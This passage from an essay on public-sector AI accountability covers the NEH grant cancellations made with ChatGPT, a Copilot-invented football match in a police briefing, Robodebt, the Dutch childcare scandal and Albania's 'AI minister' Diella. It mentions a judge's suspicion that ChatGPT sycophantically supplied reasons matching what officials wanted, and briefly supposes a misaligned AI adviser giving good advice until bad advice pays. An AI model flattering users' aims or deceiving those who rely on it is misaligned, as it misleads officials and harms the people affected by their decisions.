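| Saving a draft letter | Almost none | Standing permission, with a log |
| Asking 200 claimants for a payslip | A needless letter and some worry | One approval, after reading a sample |
| Applying the annual increase | Small errors for many people | One approval, after testing the formula and total |
| Stopping a payment | Possibly an eviction | Individual approval |

A sample gives limited assurance. If 26 of the 200 letters were wrong, a random sample of 20 would have about a 5% chance of containing none of them. The office could tolerate 26 needless requests for a payslip, but not 26 families wrongly losing their rent money. The official should read the sample before the agent sends anything, since the EDPS warns that sampling often finds errors only after they have done harm. The sample should also include enough people from different groups to reveal faults that affect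 only some of them, such as people with foreign surnames.

The Home Office used something close to batch approval for much more serious acts. Under the IPIC rules for sharing people's details with other public bodies, a manager checks a sample of the cases that caseworkers have accepted and rejected, then clicks "approve case decisions". Caseworkers have already looked at each case, and inspectors reported in 2021 that staff also checked matched cases by hand before other departments considered a sanction. Without that last check, a person whose case was not in the manager's sample could lose benefits because of an error that only one caseworker had a chance to notice.

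## Who answers when an implemented recommendation was wrong

Suppose a wrong recommendation gets past both the caseworker and the manager's sample check. The benefits office stops a claimant's £800 monthly payment because the software has matched her to the tax record of another woman with the same name. Two months later the office admits the mistake, but by then she has lost her flat. She can ask several bodies to hold someone to account, and each needs different records.

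A court or tribunal can decide whether the office acted lawfully and cancel the decision if it did not. It needs the evidence the office had at the time, the name of whoever made the decision, and their reasons. An appeal tribunal can usually reconsider the facts, while a court conducting a judicial review mostly examines how the office reached its decision.

A parliamentary committee or public inquiry is more useful when the same fault has harmed thousands of people. It looks for briefings, test results and warnings from staff that show what ministers and managers knew and when. It can make a minister explain the fault in public, and sometimes the minister resigns, but it cannot restore a claimant's payment.

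Discipline concerns one employee's conduct. An investigator needs to know what the caseworker saw on screen, what training they had and how many files they handled that day. If a manager decided to allow three minutes per case and the office kept no record of that decision, the investigator will easily identify the caseworker but may never learn of the manager's role.

Compensation depends on what the claimant lost. The £1,600 in missed payments is easy to calculate. To recover the cost of the move, she needs receipts and must show that the missed payments caused the eviction. Even then she may get only the £1,600, because unlawful action by a public body is not generally enough for English courts to award damages.

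### How DOGE ended more than 1,400 grants

The lawsuit over cancelled grants at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) produced an unusually detailed record of how officials used AI recommendations. In early April 2025, scholars, museums and other organisations received notices ending more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Three scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and seven individual grantees sued. Judge McMahon, of the federal district court in Manhattan, ruled in their favour on 7 May 2026.

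President Trump had ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). NEH staff rated the grants awarded under President Biden as high, medium, low or "not applicable". On 12 March 2025, two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or administered grants before joining the administration.

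Fox wanted to find more grants to end among those that staff had rated "not applicable". He pasted short project descriptions into ChatGPT with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The chatbot had to begin with yes or no and answer in fewer than 120 characters. Fox did not tell it what he meant by DEI, and neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

ChatGPT answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, an edition of ancient Roman laws, and the digitisation of old Boston Pops concert tapes. It also answered yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, but no for a project in which veterans and other people in West Texas would read war literature. McMahon concluded that the difference between the veterans' projects was race.

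Fox copied the answers into the spreadsheets he used to choose which grants to end. The NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, received the lists but did not know that ChatGPT had written the explanations. On 1 April he emailed Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a project if its explanation showed no connection with DEI. He added, "it's your decision" either way.

Fox and Cavanaugh rejected this advice. Fox then sent the notices from an email address outside the agency, with McDonald's typed signature. McDonald had allowed DOGE to use his name but had not typed it himself. The president's orders gave DOGE only an advisory role, but in effect DOGE made the decision and the official with the authority to make it became the adviser.

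McDonald later testified that he "was the final decider", but he could not explain why some grants survived while similar ones did not. McMahon called his name on the letters "a fig leaf". Like the English court in *Lavender*, she looked at who had really decided.

### What the court decided

The judgment rests on three grounds. DOGE had no statutory authority to end NEH grants. Ending them violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, because officials chose which grants to end based on the views the grants seemed to express and their association with the Biden administration. It also violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because officials used characteristics such as race, religion and sex in making those choices.

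ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) emphasised the finding that DOGE "blatantly used" protected characteristics. This is accurate but covers only the equal protection ground. The plaintiffs also argued that the terminations were arbitrary and capricious, a common way to challenge a badly reasoned decision under the Administrative Procedure Act. Judge McMahon did not decide that claim, so the judgment does not establish that an agency breaks the law merely by relying on a chatbot's 120-character answer.

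DOGE would have had no authority to end the grants even if Fox had read every application, so its lack of authority had nothing to do with AI. This ground would have been much weaker if McDonald had typed the same question into ChatGPT and freely accepted its answers, but the constitutional violations would probably have remained.

The government argued that any viewpoint discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon compared this to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it", and wrote that there was "no distinction to be drawn here between the Government and ChatGPT". DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. She held that when a government adopts an AI system's classifications in its official actions, those classifications become the government's own for constitutional purposes.

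She also found no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh had meaningfully reviewed the explanations. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", but the government could not name one grant he had kept because he disagreed with the chatbot. This is probably not because the recommendations were good, given ChatGPT's answer about the Boston Pops. McDonald himself rejected several of the explanations when lawyers showed them to him.

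But lack of review was only part of the problem. Fox testified that he agreed with some of the most contested answers, including one about a documentary on Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust, so more careful review might have saved the concert tapes but probably not the documentary.

McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what DOGE wanted and supplied reasons to match, which would be a case of sycophancy. Nobody seems to have tested this, and ChatGPT did sometimes answer no. By her reasoning, sycophancy would not change the government's liability, because the officials still chose to use the answers.

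### The missing records and the unpaid money

The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of the decision. None described DOGE's role, the keyword searches or the use of ChatGPT. In a 2025 preliminary ruling, McMahon found that the plaintiffs had not yet shown they were likely to win their argument that DOGE lacked authority.

In December 2025 she ruled that the record was incomplete and ordered the government to add to it. The government produced about 3,700 more documents, and the plaintiffs' lawyers used emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to reconstruct what happened. They then won on the same argument. If the court had been as reluctant to allow questions as the Supreme Court was in *Morgan*, a plausible but incomplete record might have protected DOGE.

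Some officials had also used the messaging app Signal, with messages set to delete automatically. McMahon declined to penalise the government because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone deleted them to keep them out of the lawsuit. Claimants with fewer surviving emails could lose because such messages were gone, and could find it just as hard to prove intent.

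The judgment cancels the termination notices and bars the government from ending the grants again on similar grounds. It does not order immediate payment, and grantees may need to sue in another court to enforce any right to the money. One plaintiff, Elizabeth Kadetsky, had won a $60,000 grant to write a book about a temple theft. She says the NEH required her to take a year's leave from her university job. Her grant period ended a week before the judgment.

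Neither Fox nor Cavanaugh has to pay anything under the judgment, because the plaintiffs sued them only as officials. Any appeal goes to the Second Circuit, where the argument may have little to do with ChatGPT. The Supreme Court issued two emergency orders in 2025 that limit what district courts can do about cancelled grants. McMahon found this case different from both, but a higher court could disagree.

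### A football match that never happened

In November 2025, Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham with visiting supporters banned. The ban followed a West Midlands Police briefing to the local Safety Advisory Group, which brings together the council, emergency services and others to advise on events. The briefing mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place.

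The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told members of parliament that the force did not use AI and that the match had come from a Google search. In January 2026 he wrote to the Home Affairs Committee that the match had in fact come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and said he had honestly believed his earlier answer. The committee got the correction only because somebody in the force had traced the source of the error, and without a record of the search, MPs might still have the wrong explanation.

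Copilot's hallucination, or invention of false information, was a serious fault in the briefing, but not the only one. The police inspectorate found that the force had shown confirmation bias by looking for evidence to support a ban instead of weighing all the evidence. Dutch police also disputed the force's account of violence around a Maccabi match in Amsterdam in 2024. Even if Copilot had found nothing, the force might well have recommended the ban.

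The two faults may also have reinforced each other. An officer who thinks the visiting fans are dangerous has less reason to question a fact that seems to fit the case against them. This resembles selective adherence, though the inspectorate's finding concerned the whole case for the ban, not specifically how officers treated AI output.

Guildford retired in January, after the home secretary told parliament that she had lost confidence in him. She could not dismiss him, because that power belonged to the local police and crime commissioner. Wood (2026) reported in *Police chief who presided over Maccabi-Villa scandal walked away from job* that he stepped down after a "damning" report on the force's handling of the match. He received £57,800 on leaving, according to the Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure*.

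The disciplinary process continued after he retired. On 26 August, the IOPC (2026), the police watchdog for England and Wales, announced that it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, three serving officers and a staff member. It had examined more than 600 pieces of evidence and saw an indication that three of the five may have committed gross misconduct.

One of the three is the staff member, who allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. Another is a senior officer who played a lead role in compiling the briefing and allegedly failed to ensure its accuracy. The third is Guildford, who may have failed to scrutinise such an influential document properly. The watchdog is also investigating an allegation that the briefing gave an unbalanced picture of the danger the fans posed compared with the danger they faced.

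These are still allegations, so The Jewish Chronicle's *Former West Midlands Police chief investigated for ‘gross misconduct’* (2026) described the match as "allegedly the result of an AI hallucination", despite Guildford's letter. In August the IOPC had not decided whether anyone had a case to answer. A disciplinary panel could no longer dismiss Guildford, but it could bar him from working for the police again if it found gross misconduct.

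### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Two older scandals show who bears the consequences when a faulty system runs for years. Neither involved a chatbot, and Australia's Robodebt scheme did not use AI at all. From 2015, the scheme took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported to the benefits agency. Someone who worked for six months and claimed benefits for the other six therefore appeared to have earned income while on benefits.

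The cabinet approved the scheme even though lawyers in the social services department had advised that this use of averaging was unlawful without new legislation. The government claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected roughly A$751 million before it stopped pursuing the debts. It later refunded the money and agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation in 2020 and another A$475 million in 2025.

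A royal commission criticised ministers and senior officials by name in 2023. In 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct, but it could not punish those who had left. Taxpayers paid nearly all the compensation.

The Dutch tax authority treated minor errors in parents' paperwork as fraud and reclaimed whole years of childcare benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. The authority used a risk model to pick out applications for officials to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that these officials received no information about why the model had scored an application as risky.

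Courts gave the families little help, because the country's highest administrative court accepted the strict repayment rules until 2019. A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 called the affair an "unprecedented injustice". Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned over it, but he won the next election and stayed in office.

The Dutch state offered each recognised victim at least €30,000. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, but the fine mostly moved public money from one part of the state to another. Some parents had lost their homes, jobs or marriages, which no payment could fully restore.

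### The responsibility gap

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". People normally hold someone responsible for a machine's actions only if that person could foresee and control them. But a machine that learns as it operates may follow rules that nobody wrote or could have predicted. Matthias argued that blaming the manufacturer or the operator would then be unfair, so there may be nobody to blame.

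A common reply is that people can be responsible for choosing to use something unpredictable. An agency that lets an untested system stop payments can foresee that the system will harm some claimants, even if it cannot foresee which ones. This reply is less convincing if the agency tested the system well, gave officials time to check its recommendations, and still missed a very rare error.

Even then, the benefits office would be answerable. It can explain the error to the claimant, restore her payments and cover the cost of her move even if every employee behaved sensibly. A law could require these remedies. They would help her more than a long search for someone to punish, though she might reasonably want both.

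None of the four cases fits Matthias's theory well. The government's defence in the NEH case resembled it, because Fox did not know how ChatGPT interpreted DEI. But he could have defined the term, and he could read the answers. Anyone in the West Midlands force could have checked West Ham's past fixtures, and chatbots were already well known to invent facts.

Robodebt fits even less well, because it relied on simple arithmetic and lawyers had warned that it was unlawful. The political theorist Dennis Thompson's "problem of many hands" describes it better. So many people contribute to a decision in a large organisation that each can plausibly say their part was too small to matter. This makes it hard to find out who was at fault, but someone may still have been.

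The Dutch case comes somewhat closer, since the officials who checked an application could not see why the model had scored it as risky. However, the tax authority had chosen a model that gave its staff no reasons, and had chosen to include nationality. The officials' ignorance therefore resulted from decisions that other people could have made differently.

These cases are a biased test of the theory, because courts and inquiries tend to write detailed accounts when they find someone to criticise. A real responsibility gap might leave only a closed complaint and an apology. Such gaps may also become more common as agencies use AI agents, which can cause harm through a chain of permitted actions that nobody thought to trace.

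### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how blame can fall on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, but in a moral crumple zone the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and often the people who built it. One of her examples was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where many people blamed the operators although a misleading indicator light had helped to confuse them.

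The theory applies only if the person who takes the blame had little real control. If the agency disciplined a benefits caseworker for the eviction, the theory would fit well for the one with eighty files and no access to the tax record, but not for the one with ten files who could have opened the record and did not bother.

McDonald's name was on the notices and DOGE ignored his objections, which makes him look like a candidate, but the court blamed DOGE for the terminations. He was also less helpless than an operator reading a faulty dial, because the law gave him the power to decide and he could at least have refused to let DOGE use his name. Refusing might have lost him his job without saving a single grant, so it seems fair to criticise him less than Fox and Cavanaugh.

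The West Midlands case could still fit the theory if only the staff member who used the AI search is punished. So far, though, the IOPC has been investigating the chief constable and the senior officer who played a lead role in compiling the briefing. The staff member may also have had a fair chance to check the match. It would help to know how much time they had, and whether the force had trained them to use Copilot or knew they were using it.

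Robodebt and the Dutch scandal only partly fit Elish's theory, which is about operators and explains little about a system that makes its victims prove their innocence. Frontline staff at the Australian benefits agency had to deal with people who were distressed and angry about a scheme the staff had not designed. But most of the harm fell on the people who owed nothing. They had to find payslips several years old to disprove a debt the government had not properly established.

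### Whether following an algorithm protects an official

Albright's explanation for the lenient judges in Kentucky assumes that following a recommendation reduces blame. Experiments give mixed evidence on whether the public blames officials less when they follow one. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested this in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (2024) with two survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. Participants read about a judge who agreed or disagreed with an algorithm's advice and made a mistake.

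Participants did not blame the judge significantly less for following the algorithm or significantly more for rejecting it. Advice from an algorithm affected blame no more than advice from other sources. Participants who thought the judge had abdicated responsibility by following the algorithm blamed the judge more. A judge who defers to software to avoid criticism may therefore be wrong about how the public will react, though not necessarily about how superiors or the press will.

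In *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* (2022), Bigman and colleagues found that using an algorithm gave more protection from blame. In eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring, people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, mainly because they did not think the algorithm was prejudiced. They were also less likely to hold the company responsible. The studies concerned private employers, and the algorithm seemed to be making the choice itself, whereas in the other experiments the judge clearly made the decision.

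A study of self-driving cars suggests that people may blame the human more when a human and a machine share control. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian. Participants blamed whichever of the two had made an error, but they blamed the car less when both had. This is roughly what Elish's theory would predict, though a driver who fails to brake differs in many ways from a caseworker who misses a wrong tax record.

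If these results carry over to government, an agency could influence who gets blamed for a mistake by how it describes it. Telling reporters that "the system" stopped the claimant's payment might reduce public anger at the agency. Emphasising that a caseworker had approved the recommendation might instead protect the system and the agency's contract with the supplier. Both descriptions could be true, but neither would mention the manager who allowed three minutes per case.

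## Alternatives to approval by an individual official

When something goes wrong, a rule that a caseworker must approve every recommendation draws attention to the caseworker and away from the manager who set the pace of work and the executives who bought the software. Ben Green, who ran the 2019 risk score experiments with Chen, thinks governments should stop relying on such rules. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) defines human oversight as a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result. This covers the caseworker's approval, but not a parliament's decision to allow the software.

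### Green's case against human oversight

Green collected 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. They include 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of guidance, and ten documents about American risk scores in criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty of the 41 restrict decisions made solely by computer, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

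Green argues that all of these policies require people to do something they do badly. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a token reviewer. Discretion helps only if officials know when to use it, and he cites studies in which people often rejected good recommendations and followed bad ones. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Meaningful involvement is supposed to include understanding the system, but in some experiments explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

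It is also odd that agencies often buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes.

Green concludes that the "vast majority" of research suggests people cannot oversee algorithms reliably. This seems too sweeping for simpler checks. People caught most copying slips in the emissions experiment, and call workers in Allegheny County overrode many wrong scores, as Green acknowledges. In several of the studies he cites, including his own experiments, members of the public made predictions, which is harder than comparing a date of birth with a passport. His conclusion is more convincing for mistakes about how a rule applies. It also gives agencies good reason to test their reviewers instead of assuming they will catch errors.

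Green's second objection is that human oversight makes bad tools look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they kept their discretion and received a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because there is no reason to use a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence, and if it is allowed to, the court should have asked whether it was good enough. He thinks an agency should improve or abandon any tool that officials often need to override.

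Oversight can also shift blame. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the technology companies more responsible than the officers. That seems right for the decision to use the system, but a detective who relies on a tool with that record is also careless.

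Even perfect reviewers would not satisfy Green, because he considers some uses of AI, such as police facial recognition, unjust however accurate the tools are. Better oversight would make these tools harder to oppose, which someone who finds accurate facial recognition acceptable would count as a success.

### Justifying a tool before using it

Green proposes "institutional oversight", which moves the main check to the point where an agency decides whether to adopt a tool for high-stakes decisions. He does not want algorithms to run without human oversight.

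In the first stage, the agency writes a report justifying the tool. It must show that the use is not one the law should ban outright (a "red line"). It then considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, as judged by rigorous tests and by whether outsiders can examine its code and training data. Green combines the two considerations as follows.

| | Little discretion needed | Much discretion needed |
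|---|---|---|
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only people decide |
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people decide | Only people decide |

Where people are the main decision-makers, the algorithm may contribute only if research shows that it helps. The agency must also test people and the algorithm together, because even a good caseworker using a good algorithm can make poor decisions. Green suggests starting with members of the public in a laboratory, then testing practitioners, and continuing to monitor officials once the tool is in use. The benefits office might give caseworkers old files with known answers, with and without the software's recommendations. The office could then discover, before anyone loses a payment, that three minutes per file is too short.

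In the second stage, the public or a democratically accountable body reviews the report, and the agency may not use the tool without their approval. Green's model for local governments is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to publish a report and get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could adapt the procedure they already use to collect comments on proposed rules.

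Requiring an agency's leaders to sign and publish a justification for a tool before using it would make it harder for them to blame a caseworker. It would not stop elected politicians from approving a harmful tool, particularly one aimed at an unpopular group, as Australia's cabinet did with Robodebt. But the cabinet did not have to publish a justification first, and if it had published one, outside lawyers might well have spotted the legal problem.

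### Cost, speed and chatbots

The tests could take a lot of staff time. Suppose caseworkers get 5% of files wrong on their own, and the tool would reduce this to 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, the benefits office would need about 6,700 files in each group. At 20 minutes per file, reviewing them would take all of the office's review time for about 30 weeks. Detecting an improvement from 10% to 5% would need only about 430 files per group, or two weeks' work.

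Offices could share the results, though Green notes that a tool's effects depend on local details. Even 30 weeks seems reasonable given the A$587 million in compensation for Robodebt, but much less so for a tool that sorts the office's post, so the threshold for "high-stakes" matters a great deal.

Public review also takes time. If one committee reviewed a tool each week, it would take more than eight years to review the 445 high-impact uses in the US federal inventory. Agencies could consult the public in parallel, but some tools would still be out of date before they were approved. If a tool is better than what it replaces, delay also harms the people it would help, such as claimants it would identify as missing a disability supplement.

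Developers may update the approved model a few months later. Caputo proposes a "material-model-change trigger", which would require a new procedure only when an update effectively changes the rule the system applies. An update that starts counting back pay as current income should qualify, but one that gives the same answers faster would not. The agency might not know about such a change in advance, so it would need to run the same test files after every update.

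Green's process is harder to apply to general-purpose chatbots because it assumes that an agency adopts an algorithm for a particular decision. A department might instead buy a chatbot for "drafting and research", which gives the public almost nothing to review. At the National Endowment for the Humanities, Fox could simply paste grant descriptions into ChatGPT.

An agency could instead review particular uses of AI. It might let staff use chatbots for general work but forbid them from relying on the output in decisions about benefits, grants or detention until the agency has reviewed and approved that use. Logs would help enforce this rule on office computers, but not when a minister uses a chatbot at home.

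### Automation with a named official

Green's table allows full automation when a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy. He warns that too much human involvement could make such decisions worse. For example, if a law gives a fixed winter payment to every pensioner over 75, a caseworker who approves each payment will mostly add delays and occasional mistakes.

Some laws already attribute a computer's decisions to an office-holder, but this does little unless the official knows how the system works and can stop it. They might approve the rules in the code, publish the test results, set a limit on errors and answer to parliament if the system exceeds it. They also need the power to refuse to launch the system. Otherwise, a minister could cut the budget for testing and let the official take the blame.

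Automation makes decisions more consistent. Two pensioners with the same records get the same result, regardless of their surnames or how tired the staff are. An auditor can also examine the rule once instead of interviewing 200 caseworkers.

Automation also makes mistakes consistent. Suppose staff process 50,000 payments a year and get 1% wrong, making 500 scattered errors. A program that replaces them might make no errors in most years, but once in 20 years have a fault that affects 20,000 people. That averages 1,000 errors a year, twice as many as the staff make. When the office finds the fault, it can correct all 20,000 errors at once, which it could not do with scattered errors, but many people may have missed a rent payment by then.

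A fact may also be in considerable doubt even when the law leaves no discretion about what follows from it. Robodebt's calculations were very consistent, but they used incomes that people had not earned in those fortnights. Even applying a criterion such as "over 75" correctly depends on the software having the right person's record. Many rules that look mechanical contain terms such as "living together as a couple", which require someone to judge how two people live.

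A cautious agency could automate only favourable decisions. The computer would pay anyone whose records clearly met the conditions and send all other cases to a caseworker. Most of its mistakes would then waste public money rather than leave someone unable to pay rent, though people with unusual records might wait a long time.

### Whether AI should decide when it is more accurate

A stronger claim is that AI should decide wherever it is more accurate than officials, including in cases that now call for human judgment. Green accepts that there is evidence of algorithms predicting more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants, although many that governments used had high error rates or were biased. Most judges in the bail study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. If requiring a judge's approval keeps people in jail who could safely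 have gone home, the requirement also harms people, and that harm is easy to overlook because no computer caused it. This argument would apply to more decisions if AI systems improved.

The legal scholar Aziz Huq has argued against a general right to a human decision, partly because a well-calibrated machine may serve people better. Opponents of letting AI decide reply with arguments about legitimacy, the right to contest a decision and the choice of aims.

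Being right does not give anyone authority. An expert tax lawyer, for example, has no power to decide a neighbour's tax bill. A parliament could give software that power, but the objection to letting AI decide becomes stronger if it makes most decisions across government. Voters could elect new ministers who disliked those decisions, but the ministers might have no staff left able to do the work without the system.

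Accuracy also does little to help the claimant whose back pay the system counted as income. She needs someone to listen to her explanation and change the result. An agency could let AI make the first decision and have people hear appeals, but Green points out that many people lack the means or knowledge to ask for a human review. AI could decide the appeals as well, but its accuracy on the original files does not show how well it would judge a case after the claimant adds new facts. Tests could eventually show that it does this well too. Some claimants would still want a person to hear them, and Green cites research in which people found evaluation by algorithms dehumanising.

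I think the disagreement about aims is the hardest problem for the accuracy argument, because "more accurate" has a clear meaning only once someone has decided which mistakes matter.

Suppose that, in 1,000 files, one system makes 20 mistakes, each wrongly stopping a payment, and another makes 40, each letting a small overpayment continue for an extra month. The first is more accurate, but many people would prefer the second. Judges deciding on bail likewise have to weigh the risk of a new crime against the defendant's liberty, and Green cites experiments in which seeing a risk score led people to give more weight to risk. A choice between childcare schemes may have no correct answer.

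The accuracy argument is therefore most persuasive when the question is factual, someone can later check the answer, the law permits automation, and claimants can get a hearing. Even then, high average accuracy can hide poor results for a small group, and a good record would not rule out a misaligned AI adviser that gives excellent advice until it can gain by giving bad advice.

### Using AI to scrutinise government

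Caputo suggests AI could also help outsiders check what agencies do. He describes a "capability-accountability trap" that American government has faced since 1887, when Congress created its first modern regulatory agency, for the railways. Governments need experts to manage complicated technology, but courts, legislators and voters then struggle to follow what the experts are doing. Justice John Paul Stevens admitted during the Supreme Court's deliberations over a 1984 air pollution case, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

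Caputo thinks the US Supreme Court has recently tried to restore accountability by moving power to institutions that are easier to understand. In 2024, it stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of the law. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, it ended a 90-year-old arrangement that let Congress protect officials at expert agencies from removal by the president. These changes make it clearer who is responsible but, in his view, sacrifice expertise that the government needs.

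His alternative is to make complex decisions more "scrutable", so that outsiders can understand the reasons for a decision and identify who is responsible for it. AI could explain technical material, find the assumptions that a conclusion depends on, and let a court or a member of the public ask questions about a very long record cheaply. Courts would also defer to agencies because they had audited their AI tools against set standards, rather than because of their expertise. One audit could cover thousands of decisions, so the cost of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of decisions.

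This could help a claimant who receives 300 pages of records and cannot afford a lawyer. But AI can only examine the records it receives. In the humanities grants case, it could not have discovered ChatGPT's role from the incomplete record that the government first produced. The court's AI might also miss the same problems as the agency's AI.

Deference to audits carries the risk of empty reassurance that Green identified in human oversight, especially if the agency chose the auditor. An audit can show that a system is right 98% of the time without showing whether it was right about a particular claimant. Caputo says that his proposals would need testing and legal safeguards, and he treats the use of AI to check whether agencies' decisions are correct as more speculative.

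### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his cabinet. Diella had started that January as a chatbot on the government's online services portal. Rama said it would "manage and award all public tenders" and that the tenders would become completely free of corruption (The New Daily, *AI bot appointed as minister to foil corruption*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that opposition lawmakers suspected the program was a way to hide corruption.

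Diella's legal position was much weaker than the announcement suggested. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the decree approving the cabinet did not list Diella as a member, but made Rama responsible for the virtual minister's "establishment and functioning". Albania's constitution requires ministers to be natural persons. An IT specialist told DW that Diella was "just a chatbot", and the reporter found no evidence that it had a real role in decisions.

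The law firm McCarthy Tétrault describes a more modest plan, in which Diella would help to draft terms of reference, set eligibility criteria and price limits, and check documents. A human procurement expert would review its recommendations at each stage before they became official. This conflicts with part of Rama's promise, because someone could still bribe the expert to change a recommendation. However, if nobody could change the recommendations, nobody could correct Diella's mistakes. The planned audit trail might help by showing when the expert departed from a recommendation, if someone independent reads it.

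According to Brojka (2026), in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, 2024 amendments to the country's procurement law allow AI to help draft requests for proposals, support electronic auctions, freeze and unfreeze tenders during complaints, and monitor contracts. The amendments do not list choosing the winner among these uses or say which institution would be liable if the AI went wrong. Brojka understands that the government will buy a system other than Diella for procurement, and she describes the announcements about Diella as bordering on public relations.

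The people who build an AI system and supply its data can take bribes, even though the system itself cannot. Brojka warns that a system trained on rigged tenders could go on favouring the same companies. In August 2026, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported that prosecutors had accused senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group. Prosecutors had charged the agency's director and deputy director but had not indicted anyone. The tenders did not include Diella's development. The investigation still overshadowed Diella's first anniversary in September, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

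Charter97 (2026) gives a more favourable account, citing a December 2025 analysis in which experts from the German Council on Foreign Relations said Diella had made procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. This is difficult to reconcile with the government's own timetable. In *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, a 2026 government announcement from the Media and Information Agency, the economy minister said the government aimed to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year.

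On 17 November 2026, the government presented a new model for centralised purchasing. Kalemi (2026) still called Diella a minister in the state broadcaster's headline, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. Rama said at the event that the government was ready to start building the new electronic procurement system. According to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, technology will support every step, but decision-making "will remain human". Rama also announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni (24 Orë, *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*, 2026).

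Officials were therefore still due to make the decisions more than a year after the announcement that Diella would award all tenders. But Rama also said that Diella would supervise the technical specifications, the calculation of price limits and the evaluation of bids. Specifications can decide a tender before any official compares the bids, for example by requiring a feature that only one company offers. A losing company would then need to find out whether an official, Diella or a supplier had introduced that requirement, and it could not learn this from the decree that makes Rama responsible for Diella's functioning.
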